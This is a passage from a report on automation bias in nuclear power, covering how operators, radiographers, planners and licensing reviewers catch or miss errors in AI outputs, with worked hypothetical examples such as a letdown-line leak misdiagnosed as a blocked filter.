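A fluent answer can cause an error of commission when a reader follows an invented instruction without opening the procedure. It can also cause an error of omission, because a polished summary may leave out a failed test and still seem complete, whereas rough notes have visible gaps that prompt questions.

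*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for nuclear plants, gives some support to this explanation. It cites an analysis of many studies that found people's trust in AI depended on its apparent personality, human likeness and reputation as well as its performance. But trust is an attitude, and does not always determine whether someone checks an answer. The experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, in which invented suggestions harmed people's writing, is closer to actual use, but it did not compare fluent errors with clumsy ones, so it can't show how much of the harm came from fluency.

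In their review, Yamani and colleagues discuss a possible chat interface that would let operators ask about a plant's condition. Operators who failed to recognise its mistakes could draw wrong conclusions about the equipment. They add that no one has yet studied how the particular risks of plant operation relate to trust in language models.

### When a more accurate tool lets through more errors

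Because people check accurate tools less, greater accuracy does not guarantee that fewer errors reach the plant. The share of outputs that are wrong and go uncaught is:

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors that users catch)

If a tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and its users catch 90 per cent of its errors, they accept a wrong output in 0.5 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.10). If a replacement is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases but its users catch 30 per cent of its errors, they accept a wrong output in 0.7 per cent of cases (0.01 × 0.70). Users therefore accept 40 per cent more wrong outputs from the replacement, even though it makes one-fifth as many errors.

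| Tool and users (hypothetical) | Errors in 10,000 outputs | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, users catch 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 1% wrong, users catch 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 1% wrong, users catch 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% wrong, users catch 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.4% wrong, users catch none | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The more accurate tool is better as long as its users catch more than half of its errors. They can be much less careful than before because there are fewer errors to catch, but they cannot stop checking. Once its error rate falls below 0.5 per cent, fewer errors get through than with the old tool even if nobody checks.

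This comparison assumes that errors are equally serious and equally easy to notice. A better model may eliminate the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, so users would catch a smaller share even if they worked just as hard. The remaining errors might also concern unusual faults, which matter more than routine ones. A licensee considering a replacement would need to know how many and which kinds of errors its staff catch, as well as the developer's accuracy figure.

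### Does expertise protect people?

Experts have an advantage because they know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Stein cites systematic reviews that found them generally less vulnerable than novices, but still subject to both kinds of error. Their knowledge helps only when they apply it to the output, so an expert who has stopped looking at the evidence may do no better than a novice.

Medical experiments have measured this effect in trained people. In one that Stein describes, hospital residents interpreted electrocardiograms with 57 per cent accuracy, which fell to 48 per cent when they used a system that the experimenters had altered to give inaccurate readings.

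Stein also describes a randomised trial in which clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points from baseline, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below baseline. The clinicians did not face ordinary clinical time pressure, so haste is unlikely to explain the drop.

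The loss from biased advice was 2.6 to 3.9 times the gain from accurate advice. If those effects held in everyday use, the benefit would disappear once biased advice affected between 20 and 28 per cent of cases. Most developers of medical software would hope for a much lower rate. But even if diagnoses improved on average, they could get worse for a particular kind of patient for whom the system was regularly wrong.

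The AI systems in these trials are old by current standards, so their accuracy does not indicate how accurate today's models are. The findings about wrong advice are more likely to remain valid, because they concern how trained people respond to it. It is uncertain whether nuclear engineers would react to the same degree, since they have different verification routines and usually more time.

Studies have found conflicting effects of experience. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong recommendations on mammograms, diagnostic accuracy fell at every level of experience, and the less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow the advice. Kathleen Mosier's group, however, found that more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Experience may have both effects because it teaches people the task, which helps them recognise a wrong output, but also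 accustoms them to automation that usually works, which gives them less reason to look for one.

Familiarity with AI may have a similar drawback. In an analysis that Yamani and colleagues cite, people who were more competent with AI systems, or understood them better, tended to trust them more. Some of this trust may be justified, since experienced users may choose better tools and use them better. But because the added trust could also lead them to miss errors, experience with AI is a doubtful qualification for the person who must catch them.

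Despite their professional training, US Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003 fired on two friendly aircraft that their system had classified as threats, killing three people. Stein cites an analysis that named unwarranted trust in the classification as a primary cause. The analysis traced the problem to development, training and organisational culture as well as to the crews, who had too little practice verifying targets independently.

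### A second person and a sense of responsibility

A second person is a common safeguard in nuclear work. Skitka tested this safeguard in the flight simulation, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, a pilot handled the controls while a co-pilot helped watch for events and worked on multiplication problems, which stood in for other flight duties.

Pairs in the experiment did not make significantly fewer errors of omission than people working alone, and they made no fewer errors of commission. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, and the experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size. Both members of a pair saw the same aid, and either could assume that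 the other was watching the gauges.

Skitka also varied the instructions. Some students were told they could verify the aid's directives, others were told they must, and a third group was told about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. The third group obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong directives on average, compared with 3.31 for those told they must verify and 3.84 for those told they could. The explanation did not reduce errors of omission. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, which made no measurable difference.

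The participants were students, whereas reactor crews have practised working together for years. Skitka notes that a related simulator study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, although it had no one-person crews for comparison. These results suggest that a reviewer who sees only the AI's answer and the author's signature adds much less protection than one who starts with the source records, but they give no reason to abandon second checks.

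People may check more carefully if they feel personally responsible for the outcome. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation, and those students may have been less interested in the task to begin with.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability reduces that bias by making some professional pilots accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. A link appeared only in a post hoc analysis of pilots who reported feeling accountable. Stein writes more firmly that an internalised sense of accountability reduced errors, whereas procedural compliance alone did not give the same protection. The pilot study can't show that feeling accountable was the cause, because conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible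 and check more often. Its results are little reason for a licensee to expect that an extra signature box will make people examine an AI output.

### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct outputs. Yamani and colleagues point out that users who notice errors in a chatbot may trust it less. They may also avoid it because they expect wrong information or fear for their jobs. This caution is useful if it leads them to check the answers, but harmful if it leads them to discard good advice.

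In a trial that Stein describes, participants assessed cases of chest pain with help from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. Participants would have missed these gains if they had refused all advice. In a nuclear plant, an engineer might similarly dismiss a true warning of bearing wear because last month's warning was false.

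False alarms make such dismissals more likely. The detector of unfamiliar inputs in the earlier example raised 108 flags, and only nine were correct. An engineer who learns to ignore every flag will be right 99 times but will miss all nine unknown faults. Developers can set software to warn more often so that it misses fewer problems, but if most of the extra warnings are false, people may stop responding to any warnings.

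The proportion of false alarms affects whether people obey an aid or dismiss it. In Skitka's first experiment, only six of the aid's 94 prompts were wrong. With so few false prompts, students obeyed most of them, making errors of commission, and did not dismiss the aid. With a detector whose flags are 92 per cent false, widespread dismissal is more likely. Finding where one reaction gives way to the other would require two studies that use the same task and differ only in the share of false alarms.

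Rejecting correct outputs can cancel the benefit of human supervision. If a tool gets 5 per cent of 1,000 outputs wrong, users who catch 90 per cent of the errors prevent 45 bad decisions. They lose this benefit if they also reject 45 of the 950 correct outputs (4.7 per cent) and decide badly each time. If the tool gets 1 per cent wrong and users catch 30 per cent of the errors, they prevent three bad decisions, and three such rejections among the 990 correct outputs cancel the benefit.

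Rejecting correct advice is sometimes less harmful than accepting wrong advice. If an engineer rejects correct advice to postpone an inspection, the plant pays for an inspection it did not need, but if the rejected advice was to inspect a weld, a crack may continue to grow.

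## From wrong advice to unsafe action in the control room

Crews usually use a diagnosis to choose a written procedure, which specifies the valves and pumps to operate. If the diagnosis is wrong, a crew can follow every step correctly and still harm the plant, because the steps are for a different fault.

### Choosing a procedure

A disturbance usually reaches the crew as a group of alarms. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) follows an NRC method that divides the crew's work into detecting the problem, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. People can go wrong at any stage, for example by missing one alarm among many, mistaking the cause, misjudging the time available or skipping a step. A wrong AI diagnosis enters at the assessment stage, and the plan and actions then follow from it.

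If the reactor is still running, the crew uses its abnormal operating procedures, each written for a particular kind of fault, such as a leaking pump seal. A large plant can have about a hundred of them, and different faults can set off the same alarms. Each procedure has entry conditions, which are the readings a crew should see before using it. Choosing the wrong procedure, or choosing too late, can turn a manageable fault into an emergency, so developers see helping with this choice as a good use of AI.

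Cho and Lee's design, from a South Korean university, shows the most likely fault in a yellow panel beside a button that opens the matching procedure. The same screen lists which entry conditions the plant currently meets, warns of faulty instruments and gives the time left before an automatic trip. Other possible diagnoses, with their confidence levels, appear only when the operator selects the main result, so a hurried operator could open the procedure without seeing them. The list of entry conditions is a better safeguard than these other diagnoses because it is always on the screen. However, Cho and Lee have not yet tested the design with operators, so nobody knows how often a crew would read the list.

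### A leak diagnosed as a blockage

Pressurised-water reactors continuously draw off some coolant through a pipe called the letdown line, cool and filter it, collect it in a tank and pump it back. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulator test at Idaho National Laboratory in which this line developed a small leak at full power. The diagnostic program PROAID detected the fault within 18 seconds, whereas the plant's own alarms would have taken 26 minutes. PROAID could not tell whether the line was broken or blocked. The support system advised a procedure that isolates the line while the plant keeps running, which is a sensible response to either fault.

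Suppose instead that the crew has an AI classifier that must choose one fault, and it displays "Letdown filter blocked, confidence 96%". The flows and volumes in this example are invented, but the 18 seconds and the 26 minutes come from the test.

Before the leak, 300 litres a minute leave the reactor circuit and 300 return. The leak lets 30 litres a minute escape upstream of the flow meter, so the meter shows 270. A blocked filter could produce the same reading, but the tank level would stay steady because less water would leave the reactor circuit and automatic controls would reduce the return flow to match. With the leak, the tank receives only 270 litres a minute while the pumps still return 300 to the circuit, so the tank loses 30 litres a minute. Its low-level alarm sounds after 26 minutes, when it has lost 780 litres.

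| Time since the leak began | Event | What could expose the error | Time left before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds | The AI reports a blocked filter | Almost nothing, as the tank has lost only 9 litres | 25 min 42 s |
| 3 minutes | The supervisor opens the blocked-filter procedure | An entry condition: the pressure drop across the filter should be high, but it isn't | 23 min |
| 5 minutes | An operator opens a second flow path, and the leak grows to 45 litres a minute | A colleague who questions the choice of procedure as well as the choice of valve | 14 min |
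| 10 minutes | The flow meter shows 300 again | The water balance: 345 litres a minute leave the tank and 300 arrive | 9 min |
| 19 minutes | The tank's low-level alarm sounds | The alarm procedure, which tells the crew to look for a leak | None |

The wrong action appears to work because the meter returns to normal when the operator opens the second flow path, as it would if the filter were blocked. A crew that watches only this meter will be more confident of the diagnosis at ten minutes than at three.

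Checking the pressure drop is the best chance to catch the error because it comes before anyone moves a valve. A blocked filter raises the pressure drop, while a leak upstream slightly lowers it. But the check works only if the procedure includes it and someone reads the gauge. The tank level is less reliable than it looks because many plants top up the tank automatically, so the crew would have to notice that the plant was adding water more often than usual.

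With correct advice, a crew that isolated the line at three minutes would lose 90 litres of coolant. With no AI, a crew that isolated it three minutes after the alarm would lose 870 litres. The misled crew would lose 915 litres if it recovered equally quickly after its own alarm, only slightly more than with no AI. If it kept believing the blocked-filter explanation for another ten minutes, it would lose 1,365 litres. None of these losses threatens the core, but the leaking water is radioactive, and the crew might send someone to inspect the filter beside the leak.

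The alarm limits the harm because it depends only on a level gauge and a fixed threshold. A turbine display that Ulrich and colleagues tested shows how an AI system could weaken such a check. When its software diagnosed a faulty sensor, the display replaced the reading with an estimate and notified the operator of the change. This is useful if the sensor is faulty. But if the software in the letdown scenario wrongly attributed the falling tank level to a faulty gauge, it could replace the reading that contradicts its diagnosis.

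Another crew member may catch the error, and is more likely to if they are looking at different information. In the Idaho tests, operators seemed to respond faster when they had the computerised procedures at the control boards instead of at the supervisor's desk. They also said they tended to concentrate on the procedure and neglect other information. A supervisor watching the whole plant is more likely to notice the tank than one following the same procedure on a second screen.

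### Three Mile Island

In 1979, with no AI involved, a larger undetected leak damaged the core at Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March, when the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor coolant. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Rising pressure then opened the relief valve, which stuck open while its panel light suggested it had closed.

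Another reading seemed to confirm that no coolant was escaping. The reactor vessel had no water-level instrument because it was always full in normal operation, so the crew judged the water in the core by the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the coolant. That level was high, which suggested that the plant had plenty of water.

The crew's actions made sense for such a plant. Operators turned off the main coolant pumps when the falling pressure made them vibrate, and cut back the flow of emergency cooling water when it seemed likely to fill the pressuriser completely. The core overheated and partly melted, although the NRC reports that the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

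The crew's mistaken belief delayed the right response and led them to reduce a safeguard that was already working. A wrong AI diagnosis could do the same. If software attributed the signs of a leak to a faulty sensor, a crew might stop emergency cooling that the plant needed.

In other respects the comparison with AI is weak. The crew inferred the valve's position from the valve light, whereas an AI system makes the inference itself and may add reasons and a confidence figure that make it more persuasive. An AI model is also much harder to repair than the light, which had one fixed flaw that engineers could correct by sensing the valve's position directly.

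Misplaced trust in an indicator was only one cause of the accident. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), published eight days after the accident began, identified six potential human, design and mechanical failures. One was that closed valves had disabled both trains of the steam generators' backup water supply before the main supply failed.

AI software that compared the falling coolant pressure with the high temperature in the valve's discharge pipe could have suggested to the crew within minutes that the valve was stuck open. But a model trained only on leaks that lower the pressuriser level might have made the same mistake as the crew, and it would also have had no reading of the water level in the core.

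### Emergency procedures that work without a diagnosis

Before the accident, American emergency procedures generally required a crew to identify what had gone wrong before choosing a response. Afterwards, the industry rewrote the procedures around symptoms. At Westinghouse-designed plants, for example, a crew member repeatedly checks a short list of safety functions, such as whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether the core has enough cooling. If cooling is inadequate, the crew begins a procedure to restore it, whatever they believe caused the problem.

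These procedures also guard against the crew's mistake at Three Mile Island. Before reducing emergency cooling, operators must confirm several conditions, including that the coolant is far enough below its boiling point. They cannot rely on a high pressuriser level alone. If an AI system wrongly reported that there was no leak, a crew that checked these conditions could still find the coolant too close to boiling and leave the emergency water flowing.

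But this protection starts late. Crews enter the emergency procedures when the reactor has tripped or needs to trip, or when emergency cooling has started. In the letdown scenario the reactor is still running, so the crew must choose among abnormal operating procedures based on the diagnosis. The automatic protection system can still trip the reactor if the plant deteriorates far enough, but it will not alert the crew that they are using the wrong procedure.

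The emergency procedures also protect the crew only if someone checks each step against the plant's condition. In the Idaho tests, the computerised procedures for abnormal events showed current readings and trends within each step and guided operators to the appropriate path. Both crews that tried them in 2016 considered this information a significant improvement. Such a system remains a useful check on an AI diagnosis if it uses the readings to choose the path. If it relied on the diagnosis instead, a single misdiagnosis could lead the crew to the wrong procedure and the wrong path through it.

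### Experiments in which the advice helped

Researchers have tested computerised advice for nuclear operators for more than three decades and have mostly reported benefits. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a 1991 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Plant operators worked on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. They made better diagnoses when they used DISKET, a Japanese program that diagnosed faults from rules written by experts.

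A Taiwanese system built to help operators choose a procedure appears to originate in a master's thesis by Hsieh (謝, 2010), *A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures*. The thesis describes software that combines unusual symptoms and identifies the most suitable procedure. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, summarise an experiment on such a system with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new operators. The students first received training and had to pass a qualification test. With the system, they made 25 per cent fewer errors, took 25 per cent less time to decide, were 18 per cent more accurate and reported a lower mental workload. *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* similarly found that quick suggestions of likely procedures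 made diagnosis easier and reduced errors.

These are substantial gains, but Abbas and colleagues do not state in their summary how often the advice was wrong. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how reliable the system must be for its benefits to outweigh its harms. The participants were students, and licensed operators might gain less because they already know the procedures, or more because they can make better use of good advice.

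The lower workload is harder to interpret. In their own experiment, Abbas and colleagues had 47 people manage faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, and report that AI recommendations reduced perceived workload and improved situational awareness. The same result would be welcome in a reactor control room, where operators may face many alarms at once. *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, which concerns a nuclear simulation, warns that advice can leave operators with too little to do if they merely follow it, or too much if they must also understand and check another system. A fall in workload may therefore mean that the software has helped, or that people have stopped checking it.

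Ulrich and colleagues tested their support system in workshops in 2016 and 2017 with three crews of three licensed operators, all from the same plant. The researchers relied on discussion and observation because nine participants were too few for meaningful statistics. In one test, a seal on a reactor coolant pump began to leak too slowly to set off any plant alarm. PROAID located the fault within a few seconds, and the operators used pressure readings to confirm it within two minutes. The crew used the software's advice to decide where to look and then checked the plant, which is how such advice should work.

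The operators found the early warnings useful but saw how they could mislead. During the letdown leak, the display highlighted the suspect pipes, and the operators said this might draw attention to the wrong information. They would have preferred the display to emphasise the reduced flow. They also feared that a wrong diagnosis would direct them away from the real fault. Ulrich and colleagues respond that operators can dismiss the warning and see the suspect component among the related equipment. The leak and seal tests could not show whether these safeguards are enough, because the software pointed to the right part of the plant both times.

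### Licensed crews when automation fails

Experiments on automation failure offer some evidence about what happens when a crew gets unreliable help. They often test the "lumberjack model", which predicts that more automation improves performance in routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails. The model is named for the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' awareness of the situation rose as automation increased, whereas the model predicts a decrease. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

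Older studies gave similar results. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four of them. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the records and identified 17 probable cases of operators losing track of what the automation was doing, but did not find the expected decline in performance. In an experiment from about 2002 on one of the French company EDF's simulators, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on performance during failures.

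The EDF result deserves little weight. In one place the presentation describes its participants as mostly engineers, and in another as licensed operators. They worked alone instead of in crews. The reported statistics also suggest that the experiment was very small, with only six participants if each tried all three degrees of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in the main analysis supporting the lumberjack model included anyone other than students. Reactor crews know their plant and work with detailed procedures, so they may well cope better than students. This is a good reason not to apply the error rates from Skitka's flight simulation directly to a control room.

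But these results don't show that crews would notice a wrong AI diagnosis. The experiments varied how much of a task the automation performed, and small experiments can miss real effects. Also, when automation stops, operators can usually see that they must take over, but software that names the wrong fault keeps working normally, so operators have to discover the error from other evidence.

### The missing experiment

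A literature search found no published experiment in which licensed crews received wrong advice from a current AI system, though one may exist. The lack of data partly predates these systems. The NRC lists errors of commission, which would include following a wrong diagnosis, among the key gaps in the data it uses to study human reliability.

Yamani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were testing whether colour-coding the confidence of a language model's outputs changes people's trust, behaviour and eye movements. They were also extending the work to compare university students with employees of Idaho National Laboratory. That comparison could show whether nuclear laboratory employees rely on such outputs differently from students, but it will not show how a licensed crew behaves when alarms are sounding and the AI has identified the wrong fault.

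## Reliance on AI in inspection, maintenance and safety documents

A crew that acts on a wrong diagnosis usually gets an alarm or a contradictory reading within minutes. Inspectors, maintenance planners and safety engineers have days or months to check an AI output before anyone acts on it. But if they accept a wrong one, there may be no sign of the error for years, because a pipe with a flawed weld, for example, carries water normally until the flaw grows.

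### From a missed flaw to an accepted weld

Radiographers X-ray welds and search the films for pores, long gas cavities called wormholes, and lack of fusion, where the weld metal has not bonded to the pipe. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) describes a plan to let AI read the films first. ONR examined the plan in a regulatory sandbox with Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C. In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and licensees work through a proposed use before anyone deploys it.

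One AI component would sort the films into "cleared" and "with defects", and another would sort the defects into "actionable" and "acceptable". A radiographer would then review every film with an actionable defect but look at the cleared films only periodically. ONR estimates the benefit at roughly £20 million for a typical new power station.

Suppose a weld has a thin lack of fusion that shows on the film only as a faint line. The AI clears the film, and no person looks at it because it is not in that month's sample for human review. The record lists the weld as accepted, and contractors install the pipe and cover it with insulation. Relying on that record, a safety engineer later writes that every weld in the system passed radiography. ONR treats the AI as one part of several independent levels of protection, and a pressure test, a later ultrasonic inspection or a leak may still reveal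 the flaw. Until then, nobody has a reason to go back to the film.

The developers aim for the current industry standard, a 90 per cent probability of detecting an actionable defect, at 95 per cent confidence. Software that found all 29 defects in a test would meet this target, because software with a true detection rate below 90 per cent would find all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 29 is 0.047). If the two AI components make independent errors, each must be right about 95 per cent of the time for the pair to reach 90 per cent.

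But 29 defects are a small sample of the ways a weld can go wrong, and ONR notes that careful manufacturing leaves few real defects to learn from. The developers also train and test their models without images of normal welds, so the tests cannot measure how many sound welds the software would flag. Radiographers who get too many false flags may start to dismiss the true ones.

### Why cleared films get less scrutiny

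In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 films, 100 show an actionable defect. The AI flags 90 of these and, by mistake, 495 sound welds. It clears the other 9,415 films, ten of which show a defect. A radiographer who used to find a defect in one film in 100 would now find one in about 940 cleared films. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (2021) cites two studies which concluded that inspectors decide whether to keep looking based on how likely a defect is. A radiographer who spends less time on cleared films is therefore responding to a real drop in the defect rate, but only a careful look would find the remaining defects.

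Sampling may not correct this. If the radiographer reviews 5 per cent of the cleared films and catches 90 per cent of any defects in them, there is a 63 per cent chance of finding none of the ten. The licensee could easily take finding none as proof that the AI misses nothing. The radiographer would have to review about 2,150 cleared films for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

| Who examines the films (hypothetical) | Defective welds missed, out of 100 |
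|---|---|
| A radiographer alone, who catches 90% | 10 |
| AI first, then a radiographer who reviews the flagged films and 5% of the cleared ones | 9.6 |
| AI and a radiographer, who each examine every film independently | 1 |
| A radiographer who examines every film after seeing the AI result, and catches half of the defects the AI missed | 5 |

These figures assume that the radiographer confirms every correct flag. In practice, the independent arrangement would miss more than one defect, because a faint line is hard for both the software and the radiographer to see.

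The planned arrangement would miss about as many defects as a radiographer working alone, and the radiographer would have nearly 9,000 fewer films to read. This may be worthwhile if its misses are similar to the radiographer's. But a tired radiographer's misses are likely to be scattered across the plant, while a model may repeatedly miss one kind of flaw, such as the kind a particular welding machine produces. Several of the ten missed defects could then be in the same cooling system.

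A physical measurement can provide a more independent check. The same ONR project considered AI that picks out certain items from mixed radioactive waste, with a separate gamma detector to check their radioactivity. The AI currently detects about 80 per cent of the items, while the existing manual process, which also uses gamma checks, puts none in the wrong category. The detector can reveal a wrong identification, but if it measures only the items the AI has picked out, it cannot find those the AI missed.

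### What inspectors do with automated help

Evidence from inspectors is limited, partly because few work with AI yet. According to *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, 2025), people still analyse most inspection data by hand or with simple rules, such as marking any signal above a threshold.

The closest study is *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), a dissertation from Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing. Participants evaluated inspection data with an automated aid that made some errors. They accepted some of the errors and rejected some correct results, which made defect sizing less reliable overall. Telling participants that the aid was highly reliable did not change how they perceived its performance. Bertović links accepting errors to less checking and a low willingness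 to take risks. Cautious people may have felt safer agreeing with the aid, so a licensee should not assume that a cautious inspector will be sceptical of it. The rejection of correct results is harder to interpret because some participants may have misunderstood the task.

In another experiment, Bertović tested what happens when two people inspect the same data one after the other. The first person worked just as hard after learning that somebody else would repeat the task. The second performed better, not worse, after learning that the first was more experienced. Both results contradicted the hypotheses, and limitations in the method may partly explain them. In Skitka's experiment, pairs who watched the same automated aid at the same time did no better than individuals. A second inspection may therefore work best as a separate task, though the two experiments differ too much to prove this.

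*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that AI explanations improved performance in research on the inspection of electronic products at a Siemens site in Switzerland. This seems to conflict with the medical trial in which explanations gave clinicians little protection against biased advice. The results may differ because an inspector can look at the spot the software has marked and see whether a defect is there. When the software misses a defect, there is no mark to check, so explanations are more likely to prevent errors of commission than errors of omission.

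Inspectors also need to learn about their misses, but an inspector who wrongly accepts a weld at a plant may never find out. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* describes a training tool that showed nine trainees their hits, misses and false calls after each image. Their detection rates appeared to improve quickly, although the group was too small to be sure.

### When AI decides what to inspect

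AI could also determine whether an inspection takes place. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* (2023) reports on an earlier sandbox, which considered software to support claims about the structural integrity of plant components. Human inspectors, helped by modelling, have about a 90 per cent probability of detecting a defect. The software would recommend things to inspect if used as an adviser, but as a "supervisor" it could also rule out inspections, which would then not happen. Skipping these inspections could spare inspectors an unnecessary radiation dose and free them for more useful work.

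If an adviser wrongly recommends an inspection, inspectors lose some time and find nothing, but they gain evidence about the software's accuracy. A supervisor who wrongly rules out an inspection leaves no result to learn from and no image to re-examine later. Without that result in its training data, a retrained model may repeat the recommendation to skip the inspection.

A panel now considers the inspection reports before anyone makes a decision. The participants described three ways to add AI. It could supply evidence to the panel, bypass the panel but leave its decisions open to human review, or make continuous decisions without human review. They expected human experts to keep making the most significant decisions at first, perhaps with one panel member representing the AI system. That person could explain the system's limits, but might also defend its conclusions.

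The group wanted users to distrust the AI at first, but recognised that people tend to trust technology and that an operator may eventually have to justify overruling the AI. A busy inspector has a reason to agree with the software if agreeing requires no comment but disagreeing requires a written justification.

ONR and the Environment Agency also advise licensees to assume that a model's original training data are inadequate for a new operation unless they can show otherwise. For example, the 90 per cent target for radiographs applies to detection in a test, and the rate in service could be lower if the films differ from those in the test.

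Neither sandbox produced a formal regulatory position. In 2026 ONR found no fundamental conflict between the proposed uses and existing regulation, but it had limited information, and safety would depend on the detailed design.

### Maintenance that looks unnecessary

A planner may wrongly drop a maintenance task because the task has been working. Suppose technicians replace a relay in the turbine's trip circuit every two years, and the removed relays nearly always test sound because they haven't had time to age. An AI system that analyses these records may report that the replacements achieve little. The records contain few aged relays, so the system has little basis for predicting how they behave.

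CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of AI software that recommends less turbine maintenance, after which the reactor trips more often. Suppose needless turbine trips rise from two every ten years to three. At the higher rate, the plant still has a 55 per cent chance of going two years without one, compared with 67 per cent before. The planner who accepted the recommendation will therefore probably see two years without a trip, which will seem to confirm it, and may drop other tasks as a result. If ten similar plants shared their records, the expected number of trips across them would rise from two a year to three, but it would still take several years to rule out chance.

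If each of these turbine trips also trips the reactor, the protection system must work one extra time every ten years. If the system fails once in 10,000 demands, this adds one failure every 100,000 years. This rate is low, but one of the regulators' key safety principles is that a plant should not place undue demands on its protection systems.

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend considering whether a tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. For the relay, a planner could ask for failure records from plants that replace theirs less often, because reading the software's summary of the same two-year replacements would add almost nothing.

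Using AI to sort defect reports carries a similar risk, because staff may never reopen a report that software has classed as minor. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. If 200 of a plant's 10,000 reports in a year are significant, software that classed every report as minor would be 98 per cent accurate but would miss all 200. A useful check would have someone read a large sample of the reports classed as minor, without seeing the AI's classification, and count the significant ones. It would also need to look for patterns, since ten reports of a valve that sticks slightly may each be minor but together suggest that the valve is failing.

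### Safety documents and slow review

Errors in a document can be harder to find than errors in an image. ONR considers a single-purpose system that identifies defects on radiographs easier for a person to validate than a general-purpose generative system. A reviewer of a safety document must check its statements against their sources and also notice what is missing.

Suppose an analysis concludes that a cooling pump will deliver enough water if both its inlet valves are open. An AI system turns the analysis into part of a licence application and omits the condition. The shortened statement matches the conclusion of the analysis and reads well. If the reviewer accepts it, staff may later write a maintenance procedure that closes one valve while the reactor is running. The pump would then deliver too little water in an accident, and nobody would know beforehand.

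Stein accepts that slow review has protections that urgent work lacks. Reviewers have time to think, several groups usually examine a submission, and reviewers must write down reasons that others can challenge. But reviewers also have months or years to get used to a reliable system and stop checking it. Nuclear submissions are too long and technical to absorb easily in full, so reviewers have a strong incentive to leave the completeness check to the software. Written reasons give little protection if reviewers copy them from the AI.

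Reviewers who no longer do routine checks may also lose the skill to recognise an AI error. The organisation could keep processing applications at the same speed, so its managers might not notice the loss. ONR raises the same concern, particularly for work in which people are supposed to make the final decision.

Responsibility can also become so widely shared that nobody checks properly. If three reviewers each independently catch half of the errors, 12.5 per cent get past all three. If each reads less carefully because of the other two and catches 20 per cent, about 51 per cent get through, slightly more than the 50 per cent that would get past a single careful reviewer.

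Stein presents this argument as a warning about the future, since AI use in nuclear regulatory review is still limited. Most of the supporting evidence comes from medicine and aviation, and Bertović found no loss of effort among people who inspected the same data in turn. But that experiment did not follow inspectors through years of work with a reliable AI system, which is the situation Stein describes. Testing reviewers only when the software is first installed would not be enough either, because their habits may change later.

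### The dispute over AI-drafted licensing documents

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, object to using language models to write licensing documents at all. They argue that licensing exists to make people reason about a plant's safety, explore the trade-offs between possible designs and communicate why the plant is safe. They think that AI will not help with these aims and that claims of faster, cheaper licensing are unsubstantiated. They also warn that a tiny mistake in licensing can be catastrophic, and that giving AI models access to sensitive nuclear data could help nuclear weapons spread.

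Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about reasoning is strongest where the analysis is new. An engineer who has to explain in writing why a valve cannot fail may discover that it can, and might miss this when editing a finished explanation. The argument is weaker for reformatting an analysis that people have already done, where the main danger is an omitted or changed detail. They go too far in calling the promised benefits impossible. Help with routine text could leave engineers more time for difficult questions, although nobody has shown that they use the time that way.

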